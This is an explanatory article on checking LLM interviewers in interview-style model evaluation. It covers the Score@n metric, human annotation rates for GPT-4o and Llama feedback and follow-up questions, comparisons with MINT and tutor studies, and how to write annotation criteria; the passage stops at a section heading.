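# Validating an LLM interviewer: human annotation of its questions and feedback

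## How a language model interviews another model, and why people check it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text that produces text in reply to text. Researchers usually compare LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In an interview-style evaluation, a second LLM (the interviewer) questions the model under test (the interviewee) instead. The interviewer asks a question, reads the answer, responds to it and asks a further question. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general form of the method, and other groups have built interviews for programming tasks, business cases and student exams.

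The interviewer is also a language model and can make mistakes, so anyone who relies on its scores needs evidence that it asks sensible questions and gives fair feedback. A direct way to get that evidence is to have a few people judge each message in a sample of the interviewer's messages. Kim and colleagues published such a check along with their method.

### Judge and interviewer

Many test questions, such as those asking for a proof or an explanation, can be answered correctly in many different wordings, and a program that compares characters with an answer key will miss most of them. Evaluators therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores text without taking part in the conversation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge as a function. Its inputs are the text to assess, the criteria, sometimes a reference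 answer, and a mode of comparison (one answer at a time, two side by side, or a whole list). It returns a score, a ranking or a label, perhaps with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. When a judge scores a benchmark, the model under test has already finished and can't use those suggestions.

An interviewer also grades answers, but it acts on the grades during the test. Kim and colleagues proposed this to address several known problems with fixed tests and judges. The benchmark's questions may have been in the interviewee's training data, so that it gets them right only by recalling the answers (data contamination). A judge may favour long answers (verbosity bias) or answers it wrote (self-enhancement bias). A fixed test also doesn't show how a model responds to correction.

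The interviewer works in three stages. In question modification, it rewords a benchmark question to produce the seed question, which opens the interview. In the feedback stage, it responds to wrong answers. It then asks follow-up questions. To grade answers and give hints, it uses a reference solution, a stored correct solution that the interviewee cannot see.

### One mathematics interview

One mathematics question in Kim and colleagues' paper is about cake and originally gives an amount as 1.5 cups. The reworded version uses *y* cups instead, and the correct answer is 5*y*. The interviewee's replies and the interviewer's wording below are invented to illustrate the procedure.

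The interviewer begins by rewording the question. An interviewee that has memorised the original question and its numerical answer gains little from this, because the new question calls for an expression in *y*. The reference solution has to change too, or the interviewer would check a correct answer of 5*y* against a number.

Suppose the interviewee sets the problem up properly but miscounts and answers 4*y*. The interviewer compares this answer with the reference solution, finds the error, and writes a hint. Kim and colleagues' prompt for this step includes the instruction "Do not reveal the solution". The interviewer could follow it by saying that the approach is sound and suggesting that the interviewee check the number by which they multiplied *y*. Adding "so the answer should be 5*y*" would be answer leakage, because it gives away what the interviewee was supposed to work out.

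The interviewee tries again and answers 5*y*. The interviewer accepts this and asks a follow-up question, such as what the answer becomes when *y* is 2 and why doubling *y* doubles the answer. An interviewee that understands its solution will say 10 and explain the proportion, while one that only adjusted a number after the hint may struggle to explain it.

The interviewer gives feedback only after it detects an error, so if the interviewee had answered 5*y* at once, the conversation would have gone straight to the follow-up. The interviewee never receives the grade itself. It receives three messages, or turns: the seed question, the hint and the follow-up. The only indication of the grade is whether a hint arrives.

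*Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2025) follows much the same pattern for programming interviews. The interviewee submits code, the evaluation system runs it, and the interviewer reads the output and any error messages alongside the reference solution. The interviewer then writes a small set of hints about the requirements that the code fails. This repeats until the interviewer finds every requirement met or the attempts run out. The hints are meant to be minimal, but one example in the paper names the file to edit, the library function to call and the exact dataset to load.

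### Counting attempts with Score@n

Because the interviewee may answer the same question several times, one score per question is not enough. Score@n is the interviewee's score at its n-th attempt, after n − 1 rounds of feedback. The cake interview counts as 0 towards Score@1 and as 1 towards Score@2. For a set of N seed questions with right-or-wrong grading, the calculation is

Score@n = (s₁(n) + s₂(n) + … + s_N(n)) / N,

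where sᵢ(n) is 1 if the interviewee has solved question i by its n-th attempt and 0 if it has not. The word "by" is there because a question solved at the second attempt has no third attempt. To keep all N questions in Score@3, the evaluator has to carry the earlier success forward. Here are five invented interviews, with the cake question first:

| Interview | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
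|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | wrong | right | none needed |
| B | right | none needed | none needed |
| C | wrong | wrong | right |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| E | right | none needed | none needed |
| **Score@n** | 2/5 = 40% | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |

Score@1 involves no feedback, and Kim and colleagues equate it with the plain LLM-judge setting, in which a model gives one answer to one question and receives one grade. Scores beyond Score@1 depend on the hints. Score@n excludes answers to follow-up questions because they are not attempts at the seed question.

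Because successes are carried forward, the score cannot fall as n grows. It is likely to rise somewhat even if the interviewer's only hint is "try again", because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and will sometimes succeed on a second try after failing the first. The 20-point rise from Score@1 to Score@2 in the table therefore combines the effect of the hint with the effect of another try.

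Rontogiannis and colleagues score a programming task by the share of its requirements that the code meets, and a requirement earns credit only if the requirements it directly depends on are also met. In a task with four requirements, for example, the last three might each depend on the first, loading the right dataset. Code that gets only the loading wrong would score 0 out of 4, and one hint that leads to a fix could raise the score to 4 out of 4. Giving the hint is a sensible way to find out whether the rest of the code is good, but it also lets a single sentence from the interviewer move the score across its whole range.

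### What an interviewer's mistake does

A judge's mistake affects only its verdict. If a judge mistakenly marks 5*y* as wrong, the interviewee's answer is unchanged, and a researcher who spots the mistake can correct the label or run a better judge over the stored answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge as a function J(x, c), which turns an item x and a criterion c into a verdict. The item x exists before the judge runs, and the judge doesn't change it.

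In an interview, the interviewer's hint depends on how it graded the first answer, and the interviewee's second answer responds to that hint. A wrong grade therefore produces a different hint, which may change the second answer. Correcting the grade afterwards does not show how the interviewee would have answered a proper hint. To find that out, someone has to rerun the interview from the faulty turn onwards.

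The interviewer can misjudge the answer to the cake question in two ways. If the interviewee correctly answers 5*y* and the interviewer marks it wrong, the interviewer sends a hint about an error that does not exist. The interviewee may then keep its answer, or it may abandon a correct solution to look for the supposed mistake. If the interviewee answers 4*y* and the interviewer misses the error, the interviewee gets no hint or second attempt, and the follow-up question builds on a false result. The interviewer can also grade an answer correctly but give a bad hint. Kim and colleagues include a full log of one mathematics interview with their method, and in it the interviewer criticizes a step the interviewee never took.

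Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, encountered the same difficulty with human participants. They built typed exams in which a model questions students, and point out that "the conversational agent is influencing the generated student work." The system decides when to move to the next topic, how much weight to give a vague answer, and whether a silent student is stuck or thinking, and each decision affects what the student writes next. Challen and Zilles therefore argue that it is not enough to refine the system until its scores on a set of documents resemble those experts would give.

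Challen and Zilles remove part of the risk by splitting the work between two models. A hidden evaluator has the rubric and the reference answers, grades the student and sends guidance to the interviewer. The interviewer talks to the student and has no reference answers to leak. In Kim and colleagues, the interviewer has the solution and is only instructed not to reveal it. Splitting the work doesn't prevent poor steering, because if the evaluator wrongly concludes that a student is stuck, the interviewer will move on when it shouldn't.

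Leaving the grading until the end doesn't help much either. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on consulting cases of the kind that firms use to select recruits. The interviewee sees only a short statement of a client's problem and has to ask the interviewer for the remaining facts. Afterwards, a separate LLM judge reads the whole conversation and scores structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication. That judge cannot disturb the conversation. But if the interviewer withheld a cost figure that the interviewee had properly asked for, the judge may accurately score the quantitative reasoning as weak even though the interviewer helped cause the weakness.

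Interviews also make models harder to compare. Challen and Zilles note that every student in an oral exam gets a slightly different exam. Likewise, two language models that start from the same seed question will receive different hints if they make different mistakes. This difference is harmless if the hints are about equally useful, which a person can only find out by reading them.

### Three questions to keep apart

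A person can check an interview for any of three things, and a good result on one is only weak evidence of a good result on the others.

Human annotators label the turns one by one with the reference solution in front of them, and can usually tell from the transcript whether each of the interviewer's messages is appropriate. A reworded question should still make sense and have a solution, a hint should address a mistake the interviewee really made without giving away the answer, and a follow-up should be relevant to the conversation.

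*Is the grade correct?* This question is about the interviewer's judgment of the answer, which can be right even when its message is inappropriate. For example, the interviewer may correctly mark 4*y* wrong but then give away the answer, 5*y*. It may also wrongly accept 4*y* and then ask a clear, polite and relevant follow-up question, which an annotator who looks only at the wording could well approve.

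*Does the final score measure the intended ability?* This question concerns the whole procedure. Social scientists call such an ability a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. A benchmark score is at best an indicator of it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

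An interview could have faultless turns and grades and still fail on this last point. In the cake interview, the interviewer criticises an answer only when it is wrong. If the grading is right, an interviewee that drops any answer when criticised will never lose a correct one this way, and it gets another attempt each time. Its Score@3 may reflect its readiness to change answers as much as its mathematical ability, and an annotator who reads the hints one at a time would have no reason to object to any of them.

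Two concepts from measurement theory apply to all three questions, and to the annotators' labels as much as to the interviewer's scores. Reliability is consistency under repetition, such as whether another annotator, or the same one a week later, would give the same turn the same label. Chehbouni and colleagues connect it with random error, the variation that appears when people repeat the same procedure.

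Labels are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Validity errors are systematic, so repeating the procedure does not expose them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but does not measure the temperature.

Annotators can agree with one another and still be wrong if their instructions are flawed. If they are told to pass every hint that is polite and on topic, they will probably all pass "Good try, but the answer is 5*y*," even though it gives away the answer.

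## A published check: annotating interviews by GPT-4o and two Llama models

Kim and colleagues had people judge whether each message from three candidate interviewers was appropriate, and used the results to choose the interviewer for their experiments. One candidate was GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI. The other two were versions of Llama 3.1, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. The larger has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the smaller has 8 billion. All three models came out in 2024.

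*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* exists in several versions. The first dates from December 2024, and a later one reports a larger check with different numbers. The paper then appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025. Anyone who quotes a rate from it should also give the version.

### The first set of labels

Four of the authors did the labelling for the first version. The interviews used competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The annotators labelled pairs of messages, one from the interviewer and one from the interviewee. They needed both because they couldn't judge a hint such as "check the number you multiplied by" without seeing the answer that prompted it. But a pair leaves out the rest of the conversation, so if an interviewer gives the same hint three times in a row, each pair may look fine on its own.

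The annotators labelled between 40 and 150 pairs per stage. This version covers feedback and follow-up questions but not question modification. The appropriateness rates, meaning the shares of messages that the annotators judged to meet the criteria, were:

| Interviewer | Feedback | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.1% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3% | 67.5% |

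More than half of the smallest model's feedback messages were inappropriate, compared with about one in seven of GPT-4o's. All three models did better at follow-up questions. This is plausible because a follow-up only has to be a sensible question about the conversation so far, while a hint given as feedback has to identify a real mistake without giving away the answer.

Kim and colleagues also give "totals" of about 90, 77 and 57% for the three models. Each total is the plain mean of the two stages, so it gives feedback and follow-ups equal weight however many of each an interview contains. An interviewee that struggles will receive more hints. In an interview with two hints and one follow-up, the expected share of appropriate messages from Llama-3.1-8B would be (2 × 46.3 + 67.5) / 3, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 89% for GPT-4o, so the weighting hardly matters for a good interviewer.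 The separate rates are still more useful than the total because they show at which stage a model fails.

### The revised figures

The later version adds question modification and has between 100 and 162 samples in each cell of the table:

| Interviewer | Question modification | Feedback | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84% | 73.5% | 85% |
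| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 58.1% | 62% |

GPT-4o's two earlier rates barely changed in the revised version. Llama-3.1-8B's feedback rate rose by almost 12 points and its follow-up rate fell by more than 5, while Llama-3.1-70B's feedback rate rose by about 4. The three models rank in the same order in every column of both tables, and feedback is the weakest stage for all of them, so those two findings look fairly solid. The exact rates for Llama-3.1-8B look less solid, since its gap with GPT-4o on feedback was 40 points in the first version and 28 in the revised one.

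The new column matters because a bad rewording can spoil everything after it, and about one in ten of GPT-4o's rewordings failed the check.

These are rates per message, and the share of interviews without any inappropriate message is lower. If mistakes in the three stages were independent, an interview with one reworded question, one hint and one follow-up would have a 0.895 × 0.858 × 0.938, or about 72%, chance of all three messages being appropriate with GPT-4o. The chance would be about 52% with Llama-3.1-70B and 26% with Llama-3.1-8B. Mistakes probably cluster on hard questions, which would leave more interviews free of mistakes than this calculation suggests, but even GPT-4o, the best of the three, would often send at least one message that an annotator would reject.

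### Details the paper leaves unstated

Kim and colleagues do not state how many people labelled each message or how they settled disagreements, and both can change a rate considerably. Suppose two annotators label 100 hints and agree that 80 pass and 8 fail, but disagree about the other 12. The rate is 80% if a hint needs both votes, 92% if it needs only one, and 86% if every vote counts separately. That 12-point spread is as wide as the revised gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on feedback. The ranking would probably be the same under any of these rules, as long as the researchers applied the same one to every model. The absolute rates are harder to interpret or to compare with another group's.

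A footnote in the later version gives some evidence on consistency. Two additional annotators labelled 100 cases, and agreement was 0.653 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kim and colleagues don't break the 100 cases down by task or stage. If the cases were spread evenly over the nine combinations of model and stage, each would have had about 11. If most were follow-up questions, the figure would be weak evidence of consistency on feedback, where the models had the most trouble and the annotators may have disagreed most.

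There is also no explanation of why the numbers changed between versions. New samples could account for much of the change, since a single label in a cell of 40 pairs moves the rate by 2.5 points. Changes to the criteria, the interviewer's prompts, the mix of questions or the annotators could also explain it. Someone who wants to reuse the method would need to respond differently to each. If the annotators had become more lenient, for example, the higher feedback rates for the two Llama models would not mean that their feedback was better than the first version showed.

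### Choosing GPT-4o as the interviewer

The check gave Kim and colleagues a reason to use GPT-4o as the interviewer in their experiments. It works reasonably well for this purpose, since they needed to know which of three models was best and GPT-4o came first in every stage in both versions. It's much less clear that a feedback rate of 86% is high enough for the scores to be trusted, and the check includes no threshold an interviewer must reach.

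The feedback rate also covers only the hints that an interviewer sent. If the interviewer misses an error and goes straight to a follow-up question, annotators have no hint to label. An interviewer could therefore overlook half of the interviewee's mistakes and still have an excellent feedback rate.

An earlier experiment shows why it is unsafe to simply choose the model that scores highest on mathematics benchmarks, although that would take less work and might well have led to the same choice here. *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 586 tasks in reasoning, programming and decision-making. The model under test gets up to five turns to solve a task, can run Python code, and can receive written feedback from a second model. To compare feedback givers, Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, as the solver and had each of seven models advise it.

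Feedback from GPT-4 raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 15.2 percentage points, but feedback from three of the seven advisers lowered it. One of those three, a version of GPT-3.5 that can read longer texts, solved more tasks than the model it was advising, yet its feedback lowered that model's success rate by 10.4 points. Feedback from CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, the weakest solver of the seven, raised the rate by 3.2 points. Evidently, a model that solves problems better doesn't always give more helpful feedback, so an evaluator has to look at the feedback itself.

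Another experiment by Wang and colleagues gives reason to doubt that rates from mathematics interviews apply to other tasks. In MINT, GPT-4 normally wrote its feedback without seeing the correct solution. When they supplied the solution, as Kim and colleagues do for their interviewer, the benefit to GPT-3.5 grew from 13.4 to 16.9 points on reasoning tasks and roughly doubled on programming. On decision-making tasks, where the model moves around a simulated household, a gain of 24.6 points became a loss of 9. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was confused by comparing GPT-3.5's actions with the supplied solution once the two had diverged. An interviewer that uses its reference solution well in mathematics might use it badly on tasks that can be solved in many ways.

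### Comparing a model's feedback with a person's

More than a year before Kim and colleagues' paper, Wang and colleagues also had people check GPT-4's feedback directly, to see whether it was as good as feedback written by a person.

They began with 113 partly completed attempts by eight different models, leaving out any that succeeded at the first turn. They cut each attempt off at a random turn and removed everything after it, including GPT-4's feedback. Two annotators, each with about half of the attempts, then wrote one message of feedback for the model at that point. Two other people compared the human message with the one GPT-4 had originally written. They chose the more helpful message and the more human-like one, or called the two equal:

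| Verdict | More helpful | More human-like |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's feedback | 54.9% | 22.1% |
| The person's feedback | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Equal | 36.3% | 69.9% |

GPT-4's feedback was judged more helpful than the person's in 62 of the 113 attempts and less helpful in 10, with 41 ties. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 continue the attempts after either the human message or GPT-4's. It succeeded in 32.7% of cases with the human message and 33.6% with GPT-4's, a difference of one success.

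The continuation test has an advantage over labelling because it measures how a hint affects the next answer instead of relying on an annotator's guess. Its results are also a reason for some caution about the labels. Annotators preferred GPT-4's feedback six times as often as the human feedback, but the two were about equally useful to GPT-3.5. The annotators may have been rewarding detail or polish that made no difference to the model.

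The comparison can't replace Kim and colleagues' yes-or-no labels, because a message can beat a hurried human message and still be wrong, and two equally bad messages count as a tie. "Helpful" in MINT also meant helpful for succeeding at the task, and revealing the answer is very helpful for that. GPT-4 was not given the solution, but it solved 69.5% of the tasks when tested on its own, against 36.2% for GPT-3.5, so it often had a correct answer that it could pass on. The message that is most helpful in this sense may be the least appropriate for an interviewer told not to reveal the solution.

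### The cost of using people

Wang and colleagues found that their annotators took an average of 96 seconds to write a feedback message. At $33.82 an hour, the average US private-sector wage in August 2023, 100 messages cost about $90. A complete run of the benchmark with GPT-4 feedback cost around $100, which they estimated was roughly 7% of the cost of hiring people. Human feedback for a complete run would therefore cost about $1,430, or $2.44 for each of the 586 tasks, compared with 17 cents per task for GPT-4.

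Kim and colleagues price human evaluation at $2.437 in their cost comparison. They don't explain how they got this figure, but it is within a tenth of a cent of the one that can be derived from MINT, so it very likely comes from there. If so, it is the price of having people instead of a model write the feedback. It supports the argument for automating interviews, but it is not an estimate of what their own annotation cost.

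Nine combinations of model and stage, with 100 to 162 samples each, require 900 to 1,458 labels. If judging a message takes as long as writing one, which is only a guess, a single annotator could label them all for roughly $800 to $1,300 at the same wage. Having a second person label everything would double the cost. This is not trivial for a small research group, but it is paid once per interviewer, whereas human interviewers would have to be paid again for every new model tested.

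### Checks on other parts of the conversation

Other papers on interactive evaluation also report human annotation, but the annotators may have judged something other than the interviewer. In *KIEval* (2024), one model (the "interactor") questions another (the "candidate"). Three of the paper's authors, who had not seen the models' outputs before, scored the candidate's responses from 1 to 4, considering factual accuracy, logical structure, conciseness and coherence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa and averaged over pairs of annotators, was 0.624. Scores like these can help establish whether an automatic grade is right, but not whether the interactor asked good questions, because nobody scored its messages.

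In *IQA-EVAL*, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model play a person asking another model for help with questions, and then rate the conversation. They compared its ratings with people's. This too is mainly evidence about the grading, because a simulated user could give the same ratings as people while asking questions that no person would ask.

*CoReflect* (2026) does check the model that drives the conversation, in this case a simulated user. Three graduate students each rated ten conversations on several aspects of the simulated user's behaviour, which gave 30 ratings per aspect. The mean ratings were high and the average Fleiss' kappa was 0.68. Because the students rated whole conversations, their scores can show that the simulated user was realistic overall, but not how often a single message went wrong. The average kappa is close to the 0.653 from Kim and colleagues and the 0.624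 from *KIEval*, but the three figures come from different kinds of judgment, so they can't be used to rank the annotation efforts by quality.

The programming interviews of Rontogiannis and colleagues, from August 2025, are closer to Kim and colleagues' design. Experts annotated how relevant and useful the interviewer's hints were. But relevance and usefulness are different criteria from appropriateness, and a hint about a missing software requirement differs from a hint about an algebra mistake, so the results cannot update the values in the tables above.

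Those tables describe three models from 2024, with the prompts and questions that Kim and colleagues used. Newer models are much better at mathematics and may well make fewer mistakes when they compare an answer with a reference solution. The results from MINT are a reason not to assume that they are also better at holding back the answer. An evaluator who replaces GPT-4o with a newer interviewer needs a new sample of labelled messages before quoting any rate for it.

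## Writing criteria that annotators can apply

Annotators need to know what "appropriate" means before they label a new sample of messages. Two careful annotators can disagree about a hint because one asks whether it would help the interviewee and the other asks whether it gives too much away. Replacing "appropriate" with narrower questions for each stage removes much of this confusion, provided that annotators can answer each question from specific evidence in the transcript.

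### Criteria for each stage

Kim and colleagues asked their annotators whether each message followed the interviewer's prompt and agreed with the reference solution. They also listed criteria for each stage, which the last column below restates as yes-or-no questions.

| Stage | Criteria in the paper | Questions for the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Question modification | Keeps the information needed to solve the problem; does not change its complexity | Can someone solve it from what is on the page? Does solving it take the same steps as before? Does the stored answer fit the new wording? |
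| Feedback | Fits the previous answer; does not contradict the reference solution; does not directly reveal the correct answer | Did the interviewee make the error that the hint addresses? Is everything in the hint true? Does the interviewee still have something to work out? |
| Follow-up questions | Relevant to the discussion; logically structured; not redundant; for science questions, grounded in the reference solution | Does it concern this problem or this answer? Is it new? Can someone check the reply against the reference solution? |

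The cake question asks how much flour two five-pound cakes need if a two-pound cake needs 1.5 cups. When the interviewer replaces 1.5 with *y*, some annotators will think the question has become harder, because algebra is harder than arithmetic. They will find it easier to agree on whether the solution takes the same steps, since both versions require multiplying the flour by five. Annotators need to check solvability separately because the prompt also lets the interviewer replace a number with "ambiguous words", and a question about "some flour" would have no definite answer.

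Kim and colleagues also used DepthQA, a set of science and technology questions. For each one, the interviewer writes a different question that the same reference solution can answer. In one example, a question about the properties of straight lines becomes a question about parallel and perpendicular lines. The annotator should check whether the reference solution covers the new question, since it makes little sense to ask whether it takes the same steps as the original.

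For feedback, "does not contradict the reference solution" is a risky criterion. Suppose the interviewee works out the flour for one pound of cake, *y*/2, and multiplies by ten, while the reference solution multiplies *y* by five. A hint that the interviewee's method is wrong would be consistent with the reference solution but false. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes treated the reference solution as the only correct answer, although its grading prompt describes the solution as just a guide. Annotators also need to be told that the solution is just a guide, and "Is everything in the hint true?" is a better question for them.

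The three feedback criteria also don't cover repetition. GPT-4o sometimes sent the same feedback several turns in a row, although its prompt prohibited this. An annotator who checks messages against the prompt will fail the second copy, but one who uses only the criteria may pass it.

Follow-up questions need different rules for different tasks. On DepthQA, the interviewer is prompted to ask about facts the interviewee left out. But Kim and colleagues criticize GPT-4o's follow-ups for asking about points the interviewee has not yet addressed. This criticism is consistent with the prompt if it concerns mathematics, where the follow-up to a correct answer is supposed to come from the interviewee's own solution. If annotators had one general sheet for both tasks, they would have to guess which rule applies.

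### One label, several labels or a scale

A single yes-or-no label per message is quick to apply and is enough to estimate how often an interviewer sends a bad message, but it doesn't record the kind of mistake. Suppose two interviewers each send 100 hints, 20 of them bad. The first interviewer's bad hints all give away the answer, while the second's complain about errors that do not exist. Both have an appropriateness rate of 80%, but the first will tend to raise the interviewee's later scores and the second will tend to lower them.

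Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, used separate labels to study a closely related task. They took 192 conversations in which a student had made a mistake in mathematics or was confused, and collected the next message from seven language models and from human tutors. Four annotators then judged each message on eight criteria. These are the percentages of messages that received the desired label on four of them:

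| Tutor | Recognises the mistake | Gives correct, relevant guidance | Does not reveal the answer | Makes the next step clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 76.0 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94.3 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 74.5 |
| Expert human | 76.0 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 76.0 |
| Novice human | 43.3 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 1.7 |

GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B score almost the same on the first two criteria, so an annotator who considered only those would call them equally good. But GPT-4 revealed the answer in about 47% of its messages, compared with about 19% for Llama-3.1-405B. Maurya and colleagues explain that GPT-4's guidance score is high partly because the messages that reveal the answer often include useful explanations.

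A rule against revealing the answer is not enough, because an interviewer could get a perfect score on leakage by replying "try again" every time. The novices, whose messages come from only 60 of the conversations, usually avoided revealing the answer, but often by writing something as vague as "this is a good try". The criteria must therefore also test whether messages are useful.

Maurya and colleagues told annotators to judge the eight criteria independently, even though they expected some to be related. This is sensible because an annotator annoyed by a leaked answer might otherwise lower the message's scores on the other criteria. Two of the criteria, an encouraging tone and human-like wording, matter for a child learning arithmetic but probably much less for a language model taking a test, so an evaluator who borrows the list can drop them. Their definition of revealing the answer is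 worth keeping because it covers any final answer, "whether correct or not", and an interviewer that announces a wrong answer also stops the interviewee from working independently.

Separate labels take longer than one overall label, and they don't distinguish a slight failure from a severe one. If a message must pass every criterion to count as appropriate, adding criteria lowers the share of appropriate messages. For example, if 95% of messages pass each of four independent criteria, 81% pass all four. That figure is not comparable with 81% from annotators who gave each message one overall label.

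A graded scale can record how serious a fault is, but it works badly when one number has to cover several qualities. On a five-point scale of hint quality, annotators might give a 3 to a very helpful hint that reveals the answer or to a vague one that reveals nothing. Experts rated the hints from one of Rontogiannis and colleagues' interviewers 4.32 out of 5 on average, but readers can't tell from that average how many hints contained the solution.

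Middle categories also need care. For the criterion of recognising a mistake, Maurya and colleagues let annotators choose "yes", "to some extent" or "no", and reserved the middle label for ambiguity or uncertainty. The percentages above count only the desired label, so "to some extent" has the same effect as "no". For feedback, a yes-or-no label on each criterion is probably the best default, with a short comment when a failure is serious.

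### A hint that helps too much

The example hint in Rontogiannis and colleagues' paper is a good test of these questions. The interviewee, OpenAI's o3-mini, was writing a program that needed Amazon reviews of electronics. The interviewer pointed out that the program read a local file or fell back on dummy data. It then told the interviewee which file to edit, and to call `load_dataset` with the dataset name "McAuley-Lab/Amazon-Reviews-2023" and the configuration "raw_review_Electronics", "as shown in the reference solution". It also asked for code comments that referred to the requirement.

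| Question | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the interviewee make this error? | Yes, if the code confirms it | The annotator has to open the program; the hint alone is not evidence |
| Is everything in the hint true? | Yes, if the names match the reference solution | The interviewer cites that solution as its source |
| Is the next step clear? | Yes | The hint names the file, function, dataset and configuration |
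| Does the interviewee still have something to work out? | No | It only has to put the names together in a line of code |
| Does the hint keep to the task's requirements? | Depends on the task | The request for comments is fair only if the task asks for them |

The details in this hint would earn it a high rating from an annotator who thinks mainly about helpfulness and a fail from one who applies the rule against revealing the solution.

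The hint is defensible because the interviewee can't deduce the string "raw_review_Electronics" by reasoning about its program. It has to recall the name or look it up, and until the data loads, the requirements that depend on the data earn no credit. Rontogiannis and colleagues found that hints helped most with requirements about datasets and the program's environment, and they suggest that the models often lacked exact location information. An evaluator who doesn't want to test knowledge of dataset names could let the interviewer supply them.

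Under that rule, the interviewer may give the dataset name and configuration. Giving the function is harder to justify, because a competent programmer should be able to find out how a library loads data. A more restrained interviewer might have written, "Your program reads a local file, but the task asks for a public dataset. The configuration you need is raw_review_Electronics. Check how the library loads a dataset by name."

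The evaluator should decide in advance what the interviewee is supposed to work out in each task and write it down, so that annotators don't have to settle this for each hint. In the cake question, this would be the answer 5*y* and perhaps the multiplication by five. In a programming task, it might be any code that satisfies a requirement, apart from names that the interviewee cannot derive.

The sheet must also specify how precisely a hint may locate an error. Kim and colleagues' prompt for mathematics allows the interviewer to address specific mistakes and give more specific hints as the interview goes on, but their prompt for science questions forbids it to tell the interviewee exactly which step is wrong. A hint such as "the mistake is in your second step" could therefore be appropriate in the mathematics interview but not in the science one.

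### Criteria for interviews with people

A model that interviews people about their experiences can put words in their mouths. This risk is comparable to leaking an answer, though such interviews usually have no reference solution or answer to leak. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) develops definitions for this setting. The paper describes a software environment of the same name that tests AI interviewers on simulated participants, and compares the results with interviews of 450 people.

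They define a leading question as one that suggests a desired or expected answer, embeds an assumption, or otherwise steers the participant towards a particular response. For example, "How disappointed were you with your doctor's advice?" is leading because it assumes the participant was disappointed, while "How did you feel about your doctor's advice?" is neutral.

An unclear question is ambiguous or hard for a typical participant to understand. This includes double-barrelled questions, which ask two things at once, such as "Did the doctor explain the diet, and could you follow it?" The annotator has to judge the wording and ignore the reply, since people sometimes give vague answers to clear questions.

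Ivey and colleagues use a scale for adaptiveness, which is how well the interviewer's questions respond to what the participant has said:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The questions ignore the answers or follow a fixed script |
| 2 | The questions stay on the participant's topic but rarely take up specific points |
| 3 | At least one question clearly builds on an answer, while others advance the planned topics |
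| 4 | The questions repeatedly build on specific answers and probe for clarification and detail |

A scale suits adaptiveness because it comes in degrees and is hard to see in a single message. Raters apply the scale to excerpts of ten turns. The instructions don't clearly separate a 3 from a 4. One or two questions that clearly engage with the answers count as "high adaptiveness", but a score of 3 also requires at least one such question. An excerpt with exactly one could get either score, so a group that reuses the scale should add a rule for that case.

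Leading questions are not always a fault. Ivey and colleagues point out that some epistemic styles of interviewing use them on purpose, while more doxastic styles may discourage them. Roughly, an epistemic interviewer challenges what people believe and asks them to defend it, and a doxastic interviewer tries to learn what people think or have experienced. InterviewPlayground therefore counts leading questions to describe the interviewer's behaviour and does not automatically treat a high count as bad.

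This distinction also applies to interviews with models. After a correct answer of 5*y*, the interviewer might ask, "Surely it should be 4*y*?" This leading question, which suggests a false answer, is appropriate if the evaluator wants to know whether the interviewee abandons correct answers under pressure, but it is a mistake if the interviewer asks it because it has misread the solution. The transcript may look the same in both cases, so annotators have to know what the interviewer was meant to do.

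### What to show the annotators

Annotators need the reference solution because without it they may accept a wrong hint that sounds right. But it can also make them too quick to reject a different method, which is the mistake GPT-4o made. Judging the interviewee's answer before opening the reference solution partly guards against this.

Annotators should also be able to report a fault in the reference solution. Otherwise they may blame the interviewer for correctly departing from it. In an automatic check, Rontogiannis and colleagues' reference programs met every requirement in only 41 of 55 tasks, although some of the apparent failures were mistakes by the LLM judge and others came from datasets that were no longer available.

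Annotators cannot apply some labels from the transcript alone. In InterviewPlayground, each simulated participant had a bank of stored memories, and experts tried to rate how well the participants remembered. The experts did poorly because they could not see the bank. A participant can give the same answer whether it has forgotten an event or never had a memory of it.

The interviewee sees the interviewer's messages but never its hidden reasoning. Kim and colleagues' annotators reviewed this reasoning for coherence. Reading it can reveal that the interviewer reached a good hint by luck, which helps predict future mistakes. But it can also affect how annotators label the message. An annotator may accept a vague hint as well aimed after reading a confident explanation, or fail a good hint because of an arithmetic slip in the reasoning. It is safer for annotators to label the message and lock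 that label before they see the reasoning and label it separately.

Annotators should see everything before the hint, or they will miss repetition and hints that together reveal the answer. It is better to hide later turns, because a hint will look better if the interviewee's next attempt succeeds, even though the interviewee might have succeeded without it. The hint's effect on the next answer is worth measuring separately.

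### Criteria that change during grading

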